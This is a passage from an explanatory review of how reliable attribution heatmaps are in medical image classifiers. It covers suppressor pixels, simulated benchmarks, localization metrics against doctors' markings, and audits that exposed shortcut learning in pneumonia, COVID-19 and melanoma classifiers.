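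A positive Gini score shows, at least in the idealized forest, that the pixel carries information about the diagnosis, either alone or together with other pixels. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) states that the score is zero only for a feature that carries no such information, but that result measures impurity by information content. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) gives a weaker result for the Gini index, where irrelevant features still score zero but some relevant ones might too.

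Real forests are further from the ideal. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, studied the equivalent score for forests that predict a number. He proved that the score divides the variation in the output cleanly among the features if they are independent and do not interact. He calls importance "intrinsically ill-defined" when features do not meet these conditions, which pixels in a medical image rarely do.

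### When the two kinds of map disagree

A pixel-by-pixel t-test handles the shoulder pixel correctly. The pixel averages 150 in both patients and controls, so the test marks it only at the usual false-positive rate. But the test misses signals that appear only when pixels are considered together.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with both problems. Two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, vary around zero, and the label depends only on whether they have the same sign. The pixels are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. Each pixel has the same average in both classes, so a t-test on any single pixel has no difference to detect, although the three pixels together determine the label exactly.

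The ideal classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Its gradients are s₂ for x₁, s₁ for x₂ and s₁ − s₂ for the suppressor x₃. If s₁ is 1.5 and s₂ is −0.5, the gradients are −0.5, 1.5 and 2. The suppressor has the largest gradient whenever the signals have opposite signs, as they do for everyone in one of the two classes. A gradient heatmap detects the combined signal that the t-test misses, but for half of the people it wrongly shows the suppressor as the brightest pixel.

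Importance maps and significance maps therefore tend to err in opposite directions, so where they disagree about a pixel, the disagreement narrows down its possible roles. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, credit Weichwald and colleagues with the idea of combining the two kinds of evidence. The table applies when both maps come from the same patients and the importance map comes from the classifier in use.

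| Importance map | Significance map | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | Marked | The pixel is linked to the diagnosis and helps the classifier. It may show disease or a shortcut. |
| Marked | Blank | The pixel is a suppressor or part of a combined signal, or its link is too weak for a study of this size to detect. |
| Blank | Marked | The pixel is linked to the diagnosis, but the classifier does not need it, perhaps because its neighbours carry the same information. |
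| Blank | Blank | Neither map gives evidence that the pixel matters. |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. A researcher who treated every such pixel as a suppressor would discard x₁ and x₂ in the example above, which carry the entire signal. The statistical association property has the same weakness when applied to single pixels, because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is associated with the label.

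### Simulated images with known answers

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a real scan, so researchers build artificial images and choose where to put the information. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, used images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appeared as blobs in the upper and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right contained only suppressors. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them.

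The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen pixel without signal, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right, yet LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6. SHAP and LRP were in between, and Pattern came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which had no signal, than to the lower left, which contained only signal. This makes sense for a classifier, since the signal in the lower left needs no correction, but a doctor would want to see the reverse.

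These images were tiny and the classifiers linear. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved to 64 by 64 pixels and to neural networks. The images contained T-shaped and L-shaped figures, each made of four squares as in the game Tetris, and there were four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the same shapes, but multiplied with the background instead of added.
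- **XOR:** both shapes in every image, with the class depending on whether they are both bright, both dark, or one of each.
- **Rigid:** a T or an L anywhere in the image, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.

The background was independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing gives neighbouring pixels similar noise, which turns background pixels into suppressors for the shape. Each dataset had 40,000 images. Clark and colleagues scored 16 attribution methods on test images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. One score was the share of all importance that fell on the shape. Another, the earth mover's distance, measured how far the importance would have to move to match the correct map.

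Scores were usually worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise, as the suppressor argument predicts. They also varied so much between tasks and networks that Clark and colleagues could not name a best method. Two networks with similar accuracy sometimes produced maps of very different quality.

For comparison, Clark and colleagues also scored the Laplace filter, a simple formula that marks edges in an image and uses no information from the classifier. On smoothed backgrounds, it beat nearly all 16 methods in the XOR and rigid tasks. The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because a smoothed background has few edges of its own, so the filter mostly marks the shape. They also warn that the shapes in the rigid task stood out more than most real objects do. Still, a doctor could not tell from a map's neat outline of an object whether the map reflects the classifier at all.

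### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) used images closer to clinical ones in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*. They took brain MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five bright artificial lesions to each. The lesions resembled white matter hyperintensities, which are common in ageing brains. The lesions in each slice were either all round or all irregular, and a network had to classify each slice by lesion shape.

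If the lesions covered n pixels, the researchers took the n highest-scoring pixels of the heatmap and calculated what share lay inside the lesions. They did this for 2,371 slices that all of the compared networks had labelled correctly. Even when an accurate network labelled a slice correctly, its heatmap could be anywhere from very good to very poor, and some heatmap methods did far better than others on the same network.

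Before training on the lesions, some of the networks had learned to classify everyday photographs, and others had learned to tell men's brain scans from women's. The networks that started with photographs were more accurate, but among networks of similar accuracy, those that started with brain scans gave better heatmaps. A hospital that chose its network by accuracy alone could therefore get worse heatmaps.

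The scoring is flawed because the inside of a lesion may look much the same whether its outline is round or irregular. A network could therefore solve the task from the outlines alone, and a heatmap that faithfully showed only the outlines would lose points for missing the inside.

Gjølbye and colleagues used smaller versions of such lesion images to test their method, PatternLocal. It starts with LIME's linear model for one image, then measures how each superpixel varies with that model's output across similar training images. This reduces the scores of suppressors. In the example with two hidden signals, LIME, SHAP and gradients all gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. In the brain scans they show, PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did. The edge filters, which had worked on the Tetris shapes, failed on the brain scans because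 the lesions had no clear edges.

PatternLocal was also the best method in the XOR and rigid tasks, except that the edge filters equalled or beat it in the rigid task with a smoothed background. However, Gjølbye and colleagues used a separate set of images to adjust every method's settings so that its maps matched the known answers as closely as possible. A hospital has no such answers, so these scores are probably higher than the methods would achieve in practice. PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with one another.

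In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately put suppressors into the images. The results show that the methods highlight strong suppressors, but not how often real scans contain them. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues add that real suppressors will not always be completely unrelated to the diagnosis, and that it is unclear how much importance a correct map should give to one that is weakly related to it.

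### Conspicuous regions

False highlights can also come from sources other than suppressors. In their 2026 experiment, Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the training images. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a shortcut. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it was unrelated to the species. In the third, none had it. The researchers then made heatmaps of the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP, two forms of LRP and an older method called deconvolution.

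The first group of networks did learn the shortcut, since their score for telling the animals apart (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label. But in all three groups, the heatmaps gave the watermark's area roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was there and about the average when it wasn't. If heatmaps show what a network has learned, the watermark should have stood out much more for the first group than for the others. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio of that area's importance to the average, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%.

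Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly reflect how conspicuous a region is. Their best evidence comes from comparing the first two groups. Networks trained with uninformative watermarks performed equally well on all the test sets, so the watermark hardly misled them, but their heatmaps highlighted it almost as strongly as the other group's did. The evidence from the third group is less clear. Those networks' score fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on test images where most dogs and few cats had watermarks, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their output, and a faithful heatmap could have marked it.

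The experiment used everyday photographs, one type of network and default settings, and it didn't include Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion. But the finding is directly relevant to the brain scans with artificial lesions. If a heatmap tends to mark whatever is bright, it will score well on bright lesions even if it reflects little of what the network does. Clark and colleagues warn that inserted lesions may make attribution methods look better than they are for this reason, and that real lesions that stand out from the surrounding tissue could do the same.

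### Should a faithful map show suppressors?

A good reply to the suppressor argument is that if changing the shoulder pixel changes the classifier's output, the classifier uses the shoulder, and a map that leaves it blank misrepresents the model. The inventors of integrated gradients made it an axiom that if two inputs differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must get some importance. Gjølbye and colleagues accept part of the reply. They relate each pixel to the model's output rather than the true diagnosis, because relating it to the diagnosis would explain the task instead of the model.

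Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that there is no single correct definition of importance, and that each definition answers a different question. For the shoulder pixel, the answers are:

- Does the output change if only this pixel changes? Yes.
- Is the pixel linked to the diagnosis by itself? No.
- Does it add information about the diagnosis once all the other pixels are known? Yes, if no other pixel reveals the exposure.
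- Would the best possible classifier do worse without it? Yes, on the same condition.

Raskutti and colleagues advise benchmarking methods against one another only when the methods address the same question. By that standard, the simulations above show that a highlight from LIME or SHAP is poor evidence that the highlighted pixel is linked to the disease, but they do not show that either method misrepresents the classifier.

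It is also debatable whether the classifier "uses" the shoulder. Retouching only the shoulder pixel changes the output. But if a technician repeats the X-ray at a higher exposure, the shoulder and the lung brighten by the same amount, and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues make this point about a similar example, in which the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor. A heatmap that marks the shoulder is correct about the retouched image, which no doctor will encounter, but misleading about the repeated X-ray.

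The clinical value of a highlight depends on how a doctor would interpret it. Haufe and colleagues describe a radiologist reading a mammogram, who would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if the model highlighted a patch she also considered cancerous, and might dismiss the model if it highlighted tissue known to have nothing to do with cancer. They present this as a plausible case, not an experimental result, but it matches Ribeiro and colleagues' argument for showing explanations to doctors. A radiologist who reasoned this way about the shoulder would reject a classifier that makes no mistakes. The reply therefore successfully defends the methods' faithfulness, but it does not support using their maps to check a classifier against medical knowledge.

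One possible solution is to give the suppressor's share of the importance to the pixel it helps. *cc-Shapley* (2026) does this with a variant of Shapley values. In its example, carbohydrate intake affects a person's blood glucose but has no link of its own to the outcome the model predicts. Ordinary Shapley values can give intake some importance because it helps interpret the glucose reading. The variant gives intake none and counts its contribution towards glucose instead. In the X-ray example, the lung would get all the colour. But the method requires knowing which features affect which others, and nobody has that information for thousands of pixels.

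A significance map can help a radiologist tell a useful suppressor, such as the shoulder, from a dangerous shortcut, such as the corner marker. A faithful heatmap highlights both in the same colour, but only the shortcut gives her reason to distrust the classifier. Only the marker differs between patients and controls, so a significance map from a large enough study would highlight it and not the shoulder. The map would also highlight infected lung, and to tell that from the marker she has to rely on her own knowledge that pneumonia affects lungs and not the corners of X-rays.

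## How highlighted regions compare with doctors' markings

On real scans, where nobody knows the correct attribution map, researchers mostly grade heatmaps on localization, with doctors' markings as the reference.

### Measuring the match

Suppose a doctor outlines a 4-pixel lesion in a 100-pixel image. A heatmap ranks all 100 pixels by importance, and the lesion's pixels come 2nd, 3rd, 6th and 20th. If the software highlights the top 6 pixels, it covers 3 of the lesion's 4.

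- **Intersection over union (IoU)** divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in either. Here it is 3/7, or 0.43.
- **Dice** doubles the number of shared pixels and divides by the two regions' sizes added together. Here it is 6/10, or 0.60.
- **Hit rate** is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the doctor's marking. This image counts as a miss, because the top-ranked pixel is outside the lesion.
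- **Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)** needs no cut-off. Precision is the share of the highlighted region that is lesion, and recall is the share of the lesion that is highlighted. The software lowers the cut-off pixel by pixel and, in a common version, averages the precision at each point where a lesion pixel joins the region. Here that gives (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 4/20)/4 = 0.47.

Dice equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it is never lower than IoU for the same two regions. AUPRC depends heavily on lesion size. On a large image, random scores give an AUPRC close to the lesion's share of the image, so an AUPRC of 0.2 is decent for a lesion that covers 1% of the image but no better than chance for one that covers 20%.

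### Eight methods on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heatmap methods on networks that detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). The methods were Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, the two combined, plain gradients, integrated gradients, smoothed versions of both gradient methods, and XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients region by region. The test images included 246 X-rays with an outlined pneumothorax and 601 with boxes around pneumonia.

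Arun and colleagues compared the heatmaps with two other kinds of map. One was the average of all the doctors' markings in the training and validation images, so it was the same for every patient and involved no classifier. The other came from networks trained on the markings to find the abnormality.

| Source of the map | AUPRC, pneumothorax | AUPRC, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
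| Average of the doctors' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI did significantly better than the average marking. Grad-CAM, the most familiar of the eight methods, did not differ significantly from the average marking on pneumothorax and scored lower than it on pneumonia. Lungs are in roughly the same place on every X-ray, so a map can score fairly well by highlighting where the disease usually occurs. The comparison with networks trained for localization is less fair to the heatmaps, because the classifiers were trained without markings. Still, it supports Arun and colleagues' advice to train a network for localization when doctors need it.

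Arun and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They used a weight-randomization check, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. It replaces the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redraws the map. A map that hardly changes reveals little about the trained network. A method passed if its original and final maps were less alike than maps of two different X-rays usually are. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia.

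XRAI, the best at localization, failed on both. Its maps matched the markings better with trained weights than with random ones, so training did have some influence on them. For four of the other methods, maps from a trained network located pneumonia no better than maps from one with random weights, and for two of those four the random network did better.

The last two checks were repeatability, which compares maps from two separately trained networks of the same design, and reproducibility, which compares maps from networks of different designs. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, repeatability on pneumothorax ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 for the heatmap methods, compared with 0.98 for the networks trained on outlines. Low repeatability is hard to interpret because two equally accurate networks may rely on different cues, and faithful maps should then differ. For a doctor, it means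 the highlighted region could move after a software update even if the diagnosis stays the same.

### Small and irregular lesions

Doctors also disagree with one another about where a lesion is, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. The 2022 CheXlocalize project measured this disagreement. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of findings on 668 test chest X-rays, and three others then marked the same images as a human benchmark (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, *Beyond Diagnosis*, 2025).

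Of the seven heatmap methods tested in the CheXlocalize study, Grad-CAM generally did best. Its average IoU was 24% below the benchmark radiologists' and its hit rate 29% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower. Heatmaps could localize a finding poorly even when the network classified it well. The network was excellent at recognizing support devices such as tubes, but the heatmap's brightest pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time.

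Grad-CAM's IoU was higher for large lesions and lower for elongated or irregular ones. This is partly because IoU falls when the highlighted patch extends beyond the lesion, even if it covers the lesion completely. If Grad-CAM centers a patch of 60 by 60 pixels on a nodule of 20 by 20, the IoU is only 400/3,600, or 0.11. The hit rate avoids this penalty. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, a 2026 report on a radiology model, similarly calls IoU and Dice the wrong measures for such maps and counts hits instead.

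But the hit rate depends on only one pixel of each map, and an enlarged heart is much easier to hit than a nodule. Whether Grad-CAM outperforms radiologists can also depend on the measure. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists', but its hit rate was no better.

### Maps that change without the prediction

A heatmap can help a doctor judge a prediction only if the two change together. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested this by subtly altering images, using data from 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRIs. They measured how strongly changes in the map correlated with changes in the prediction for seven heatmap methods. On the chest X-rays, the best score was 0.25 for sensitivity (whether the map changes when the prediction does) and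 0.12 for robustness (whether the map stays the same when the prediction does).

With a commercial vendor's prototype, altered X-rays reduced the classifier's accuracy score by 8.6% without affecting the heatmaps. Two radiologists examined 270 pairs of X-rays and correctly identified the altered images less than 45% of the time. The experiment shows that a classifier's predictions can change while its heatmaps stay the same. Alterations designed to cause this are probably rare in hospitals, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens there.

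### Scans with several channels

An MRI examination usually produces several images of the same slice, called channels, each showing different properties of the tissue. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) studied a classifier that grades brain tumours from four channels. One neurosurgeon in the study reported spending 90% of the reading time on the channel taken after injecting a contrast agent. A heatmap that outlines the tumour perfectly on another channel may therefore be of little use.

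Their score takes this into account:

score = Σₘ φₘ × (share of channel m's heatmap inside the tumour) / Σₘ φₘ

φₘ is a Shapley value that measures how much the classifier's accuracy depends on the tumour in channel m. Suppose the contrast channel has a value of 0.8 and another channel 0.2. A heatmap with 90% of its colour inside the tumour on the contrast channel and 30% on the other scores 0.78. Reversing the two percentages lowers the score to 0.42.

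Jin and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods and asked six neurosurgeons to rate the maps. They concluded that none of the methods correctly indicated how the classifier reached its decisions or how good those decisions were. Grad-CAM can only draw one map for all four input channels, because the network merges them in its first layer and Grad-CAM uses a much later layer.

Other studies report much better agreement but use looser measures. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning System for Diagnosing Glaucoma* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020), two specialists located the damage on retinal thickness maps. The match between this location and the Grad-CAM heatmap was excellent in 90.0% of cases, partial in 8.0% and absent in 2.0%. For maps of a different retinal layer, the figures were 88.0%, 6.4% and 5.6%. The study gives no rule for what counts as "excellent" and no comparison with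 an average map. Glaucoma tends to damage the same parts of the retina in different people, so an average map might also have matched well.

### Newer models

More recent classifiers have not closed the gap with radiologists. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and passes information between them. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, radiologists hit the marked region 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for Grad-CAM on the convolutional network and 38.1% on the transformer. Results also varied widely between findings. The convolutional network's hit rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at one hospital and 5% for thickening of the lung lining at two others.

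The transformer's poor result may be partly due to Grad-CAM. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), a method designed for transformers put more of its heat inside the marked region than Grad-CAM did on all three datasets. Chapagai and colleagues did not test such methods.

Heatmaps can match doctors' markings even less well when the lesions are tiny and the classifier is a foundation model, which learns from a large general image collection before developers adapt it to a specific task. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) adapted the foundation model DINOv2 to detect eye damage from diabetes. On 49 retinal photographs that the model had labelled correctly, Grad-CAM's average Dice was 0.13 and its average IoU was 0.07. Its brightest pixel fell on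 a lesion in 6 of the 49 images, and never on a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. With a sharper version of Grad-CAM, the brightest pixel fell on a lesion in 8 images. The heatmap's grid of 16 by 16 cells was very coarse for such small lesions.

In all these studies, a poor score could be the fault of either the heatmap or the classifier. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, separated the two. They asked six models that answer written questions about images whether an X-ray showed a certain finding, and kept only the cases that met three conditions:

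1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer flipped when an image editor removed the finding from the box that experts had drawn.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor changed the image outside the box.

In the 3,940 remaining cases, the model's answer depended on what was in the box, so a map that highlights somewhere else misrepresents the model. But the model may have relied on only part of the box, and a map that accurately highlights that part would still get a low IoU.

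Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods. When the models answered directly, the highest average IoU was 0.39, 0.14 and 0.23 on the three datasets. Even these figures overstate how well the methods located the boxes. The 0.39 and 0.23 came from a method whose region contained almost the entire box every time, but only 39% and 23% of that region lay inside the box. Highlighting the whole image would produce the same pattern.

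Their own method, MedFocus, did better, with IoUs of 0.54, 0.15 and 0.33. It blanks out anatomical regions such as the left lung, and highlights the region or group of regions whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. This resembles shuffling whole regions in a random forest and has the same drawback, low resolution. The list of regions comes from the dataset on which MedFocus scored 0.54, which may have raised that score.

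Some models can also be asked to point to a finding. Gosai and colleagues told GPT-5 that a finding was present and asked it to choose the square of a grid where the finding was most prominent. It was right 49.7% of the time, against 39.1% for GPT-4 and 17.7% for MedGemma, a medical model. On the same nine findings, the CheXlocalize heatmaps had reached 59.9% and the radiologists 80.1%. Pointing shows whether a model can find an abnormality when told to look for it, but the chosen square isn't an attribution map, because the model may use other parts of the image to make a diagnosis.

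### Two numbers that contradict each other

High published scores also need checking. In *A triple pronged approach for ulcerative colitis severity classification*, Ahmed, Neogi and colleagues (2025) drew boxes around the regions that SHAP highlighted in images of the colon and compared them with experts' boxes around inflammation. They report an average IoU of 0.73 and an average Dice of 0.68 across 31 images, and describe this as strong agreement. But Dice is never lower than IoU for the same pair of regions, so the two averages can't both be right if they were computed from the same comparisons.

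The IoU of 0.73 and Dice of 0.68 cannot both be right for the same pairs of boxes, because Dice is never lower than IoU. An IoU of 0.73 corresponds to a Dice of about 0.84. Swapped labels would not explain the discrepancy either, since an IoU of 0.68 would give a Dice of about 0.81, not 0.73. Ahmed and colleagues may have used different regions for the two measures or made a calculation error.

Even a correct IoU of 0.73 would be hard to interpret without a baseline. If inflammation fills 70% of the image, highlighting the whole image gives an IoU of 0.70.

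### Why a match does not settle faithfulness

A faithful heatmap can score poorly, as one highlighting the corner marker would in the invented hospital. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A tube on the X-ray is good evidence of a pneumothorax, but much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area.

A heatmap can reflect how a classifier computed its score and still miss the region that doctors marked. In Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network, the last layer produces a 10 by 10 grid of cells for each finding, and the finding's score is exactly the average of the 100 cells plus a constant. Grad-CAM shows the positive cells of this grid, which are real components of the score, yet its brightest point missed the marked region in more than four out of ten cases. The heatmap is still not fully faithful to the pixels, because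 each cell combines information from a wide area of the X-ray.

A good score is equally inconclusive. The average marking had nothing to do with any classifier, yet it matched the doctors' outlines better than most heatmaps did. In simulations, a simple edge filter did the same. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, warn that developers who choose a heatmap method because its maps look plausible may end up with one that shows doctors a convincing map for a wrong diagnosis. They advise testing first whether the maps reflect the model's decision process, and then whether plausible maps accompany right decisions more often than wrong ones.

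Weight randomization covers only part of the first test, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses the image. Replacing the highlighted pixels and measuring how the output changes is more direct. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the result depends on what replaces the pixels, the size of the altered pieces, and whether the researcher tracks the probability of the predicted diagnosis or the true one.

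Chapagai and colleagues carried out the second test at three sites. A false alarm has no lesion to outline, so they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest. They divided the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image, so evenly spread heat scores 1. For the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct findings and false alarms. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed a weight-randomization check, so the similarity between correct findings and false alarms was not due to maps that didn't depend on the network's weights.

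At the external site in Vietnam, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half the network was most confident about reduced it to 42.1%. At the hospital that supplied the training images, selecting by heatmap raised the error rate slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%. Some of those errors may come from faulty labels, because software extracted that hospital's diagnoses from written reports. The measure is also crude, because it counts a heatmap over the wrong lung as chest-centred, a mistake a radiologist might notice.

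### Forest maps and significance maps

None of these studies compares a random forest's importance map or a significance map with doctors' markings. Chapagai and colleagues trained a random forest that was nearly as accurate as the convolutional network. But its inputs were 1,024 features that the network had averaged over the whole X-ray, which removed the positions needed to draw a map. Other researchers have tested both kinds of map against artificial changes in known places, as in the simulations with thinned cortex.

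Arun and colleagues' average marking gives a rough idea of how such maps might score, because it is also a single map for all patients. It scored higher than seven of the eight heatmap methods on pneumonia, so an importance map or significance map from well-aligned X-rays might also do well. But the average marking was built from doctors' markings, and a map built only from diagnoses would probably score lower. Any fixed map would also miss disease in unusual places, which may be where doctors most need help finding it.

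## Audits of what trained classifiers relied on

An audit investigates what a particular trained classifier relies on. Auditors mostly look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease, like the corner marker in the invented hospital. They can draw heatmaps, test the classifier on images from other hospitals, or alter an image and see whether the output changes. Published audits often include heatmaps, but heatmaps were not what exposed the problem in the best-known cases.

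### A pneumonia score that rewarded recognizing the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept X-rays from Indiana as an external test. The three sets contained 158,323 X-rays in total, and pneumonia was present on 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

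Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, so a network that recognized the hospital could rank most pairs correctly. Ranking the X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

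The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore exaggerates how badly the network did in Indiana, where it performed about as well as within Mount Sinai. A controlled experiment gives better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both institutions had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two institutions but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the same pattern appeared when nearly all the pneumonia came from NIH.

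Zech and colleagues produced the heatmaps in this study with a separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. This network was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two main institutions. Its heatmaps highlighted the corners of the image and the metal token that technicians place there to mark left or right. The heatmaps illustrate how a network can recognize a hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used the token.

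A network could identify an NIH image without the token. On a grid of 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty. If a pneumonia classifier used such widespread cues, its heatmap could cover the lungs and look reasonable.

Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

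### COVID-19 classifiers that read the markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network in the same way to see what it would learn. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from journal figures and websites, and the negative images came from NIH's collection of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

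The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop, but simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The external test showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause, so DeGrave and colleagues looked for it with heatmaps from an extension of integrated gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The maps were useful because they suggested specific cues to test. Averaging the images in each collection, which requires no classifier, also revealed differences in the markers and borders.

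DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The fall divides the odds by about 280, which would turn a probability of 99% into 26%. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. This is strong evidence that the network used the marker in these two X-rays, but one pair can't show how often the marker determined the network's diagnosis.

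An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that some of the differences in patient positioning between positive and negative images also appeared in their Spanish data, so shortcuts may account for some of the performance that survived the external test. If a second hospital X-rayed its sickest pneumonia patients in bed and printed the same corner marker, the classifier from the invented hospital would do well there too, but erasing the marker would still reveal the shortcut.

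A classifier's performance can drop for reasons other than a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 network whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. To explore why, they retrained it in several ways, including with 200 different divisions of the original data, since a lucky division can inflate the first score.

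Heatmaps can highlight medically relevant regions even when the data are biased. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found that their heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important for COVID-19, but their experiments still indicated a bias in the database. Their system used one network to find the lungs and another to classify the X-ray, so the heatmaps were likely to highlight the lungs whatever the second network had learned.

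### Ink, scale bars and dark corners

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, the classifier had learned to associate the ink with melanoma, and its false-positive rate rose by 40%. Winkler and colleagues set out to test the ink, so they didn't need a heatmap to suspect it.

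In a later study, Winkler, Sies, Fink and colleagues superimposed scale bars on magnified photographs of skin lesions. Four of the scale bars cut the classifier's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it does not mistake for melanoma, to between 0% and 43.9%. Sensitivity to real melanomas did not change significantly. Because the lesions were the same, only the scale bars can explain the change in output. A comparison between hospitals can't isolate a cause this way, since patients, scanners and labels may all differ at once.

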